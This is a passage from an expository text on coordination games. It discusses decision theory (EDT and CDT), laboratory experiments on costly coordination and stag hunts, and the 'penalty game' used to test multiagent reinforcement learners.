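EDT loses its advantage if the partner is not a copy. Schwarz imagines an agent whose partner is ideally rational and certain that she is too. If not pushing is rationally permissible, her partner might not push, and if the risk of this is high enough, she ought to push. So not pushing seems to be irrational. But if it is irrational, her partner is certain to push, and she can get 100 instead of 10 by not pushing. She would then be certain to get more from an irrational act than from the rationally required one. This holds under EDT as well as CDT, because she is certain that her partner will push whatever she does.

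Richter accepted a conclusion of this kind. Schwarz thinks instead that the conclusion refutes the claim that only pushing is rational. If "rational" means maximizing expected payoff given one's beliefs, the flaw is in the first half of the argument. The agent need not think her partner is likely to refrain from pushing just because a rational partner *could*. She might be certain that he will push, in which case she should not push.

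One could reply that rational people should also have reasonable beliefs. Let *z* be the credence that any ideally reasonable person has that another such person will push. If *z* is below about 0.924, they all push, so *z* should have been 1. If it is above, none of them pushes, so *z* should have been 0. Only 0.924 itself avoids the contradiction, but then both acts are equally good, and nothing in the partner's rationality explains why he should push with exactly that probability. This is the game's mixed equilibrium. Its expectations are consistent, but as in Hi-Lo, consistency doesn't show that rational players must share them.

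### What people do when failure costs more

Economists have tested the effects of costly failure mostly with games in which several people each choose a level of effort. Each player receives the lowest effort in the group, minus a cost of *c* for every unit of her own effort. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the same level, whichever level that is, and the highest is best for all. A player who exceeds the minimum loses *c* for each extra unit, much like the High player who alone bears the loss from a mismatch. With two players and two levels, the higher effort is the best reply if the agent's credence that her partner chooses it is above *c*.

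In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 people choose effort levels from 1 to 7. When effort cost nothing, 96 per cent chose the highest level by the last round. When it cost half a unit, more than three quarters ended up at the lowest. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) attributes such patterns to uncertainty about what others will do. This is plausible because the groups were large. In a group of 15 with two levels and a cost of one half, the higher effort pays only if there is a better than even chance that all 14 others choose it. If they choose independently, each must be at least 95 per cent likely to do so.

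In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) put students in pairs instead, with a new random partner in each of ten rounds. Students could choose any effort from 110 to 170. Each unit of effort cost 0.25 in three sessions and 0.75 in three others. Choices started near the middle of the range under both costs, but by the last three rounds the average was 159 at the lower cost and 126 at the higher one. The equilibria were the same under both costs, and so was the best reply to any known choice by the partner, so neither can explain the difference.

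Goeree and Holt explain this by how much players lose from mistakes. Choosing one unit too many costs *c*, while choosing one too few costs 1 − *c*, so choosing too low loses less money when *c* is above one half. Risk dominance makes the same prediction in the version with two levels. Their model, which adds random errors to this idea, predicted averages of 154 and 126. With one setting for the amount of error, it also predicted the direction of the results in groups of three. Individual sessions varied more than the model allows. The three groups with a high cost of effort ended at 112, 131 and 135.

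These experiments do not isolate a penalty for failing to match, because a higher cost of effort also reduces the reward for success. If both players choose 170, each earns 127.5 cents when effort is cheap and only 42.5 cents when it is expensive. Stag hunt experiments come closer to isolating the penalty for playing High alone. Dal Bó and colleagues combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments and put the payoffs on a common scale. On that scale, one game is exactly Hi-Lo, and another is Hi-Lo with a penalty of 7 for playing High alone. In the first, 91 per cent of people chose High at the start and 96 per cent in the eighth round. In the second, the share fell from 53 per cent to 31 per cent. CDT's threshold for playing High rises from one third in the first game to 0.8 in the second, so the difference is in the expected direction, although the figures come from different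 experiments with different procedures.

Across all the data, people chose the better option less often when choosing it alone cost them more, and the effect grew with experience. But in some sessions everyone chose the better option even though the other was risk-dominant. In a new experiment, Dal Bó and colleagues also found games in which only a minority chose the risk-dominant option. They got similar results with payments designed to remove the effect of people's attitudes to risk, which suggests that uncertainty about other players mattered more than a general dislike of gambling.

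The penalty of 7 comes from an experiment that Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck published in 2001. They compared three stag hunts that all had a threshold of 0.8 but differed in how much a player lost by not making the best reply. A causal decision theorist with a fixed credence would act the same way in all three, but real players did not. In a game where these losses were a tenth as large, relative to the gain from the better match, 70 per cent chose the better option at first and 55 per cent still did in the eighth round. Since fewer than 80 per cent chose the better option, the safer one was the best reply, and players had more reason to learn this when the losses were larger.

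A follow-up experiment gives reason to doubt that explanation. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the incentive to make the best reply from the relative riskiness of the two options, measured by the range of payoffs each can give. Changing the relative riskiness sharply affected how often people chose the safer option, but increasing the incentive alone had no effect.

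A charge can also help people coordinate without changing any threshold. In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) took people who had settled on a poor equilibrium and charged them a fee to play. The fee was high enough that they would lose money by staying at that equilibrium, and they moved to better ones. In Hi-Lo, a fee of 1.5 would leave players with 0.5 each from High-High and a loss of 0.5 each from Low-Low. If players may refuse to play, someone who pays the fee presumably expects to play High, and her partner can infer this. Game theorists call this kind of inference forward induction.

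But coordination also improved when everyone had to pay, so that paying revealed nothing. A compulsory fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so by itself it doesn't change what any of the three decision theories recommends. Cachon and Camerer suggest that people expect others to avoid options that are certain to lose money. If so, the fee works like a focal point by changing a player's credence about her partner, and CDT then recommends High. The effect was less reliable in a harder game, where the payoff depended on the lowest choice in the group instead of the middle one. In that game a compulsory fee was not enough, and people needed to infer what others would do from their choice to pay.

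Neither effect would help players in the plain matching game decide which side to choose. If *k* is 3, a causal decision theorist enters only if she is more than 75 per cent confident that her partner will choose a particular side. Her partner can infer from her entry that she is this confident, but not whether she expects heads or tails. A compulsory fee lowers the payoffs from matching on heads and matching on tails equally.

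### The penalty game for learning agents

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to make separate programs learn to cooperate. Claus and Boutilier introduced a standard test in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Two agents repeatedly choose among three actions and receive the same reward:

| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
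| First | 10 | 0 | −*k* |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Last | −*k* | 0 | 10 |

The agents get the highest reward, 10, if both choose the first action or both choose the last, but they lose *k* if one chooses the first and the other the last. The middle action never brings a penalty. An agent that learns by averaging its rewards while its partner explores at random will value the first and last actions at (10 − *k*)/3 each and the middle one at 2/3. When *k* is above 8, the middle action looks best, so both agents tend to settle on it and get 2 each time instead of 10. Claus and Boutilier found that their agents reached one of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew.

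In 2000, Lauer and Riedmiller proposed a remedy in which each agent remembers only the highest reward an action has ever produced, so penalties from its partner's exploration don't lower its estimate. The first and last actions are then both worth 10. To break the tie, an agent changes its preferred action only when it discovers a higher reward than before, so the first time the two agents succeed together, both adopt the actions they have just taken. This method reliably finds a best outcome when rewards are fixed. When rewards vary by chance, an agent can overrate an action that once produced a high reward by luck, so later methods also count how often the best reward occurs or gradually ignore fewer low rewards.

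These agents can ignore penalties during training because they will play together again and can remember what worked. Two strangers who play the penalty game once have no such history, and they have no way to tell the first action from the last. If each picks one of those two actions at random, they average (10 − *k*)/2, which is less than the 2 they could get from the middle action when *k* is above 6.
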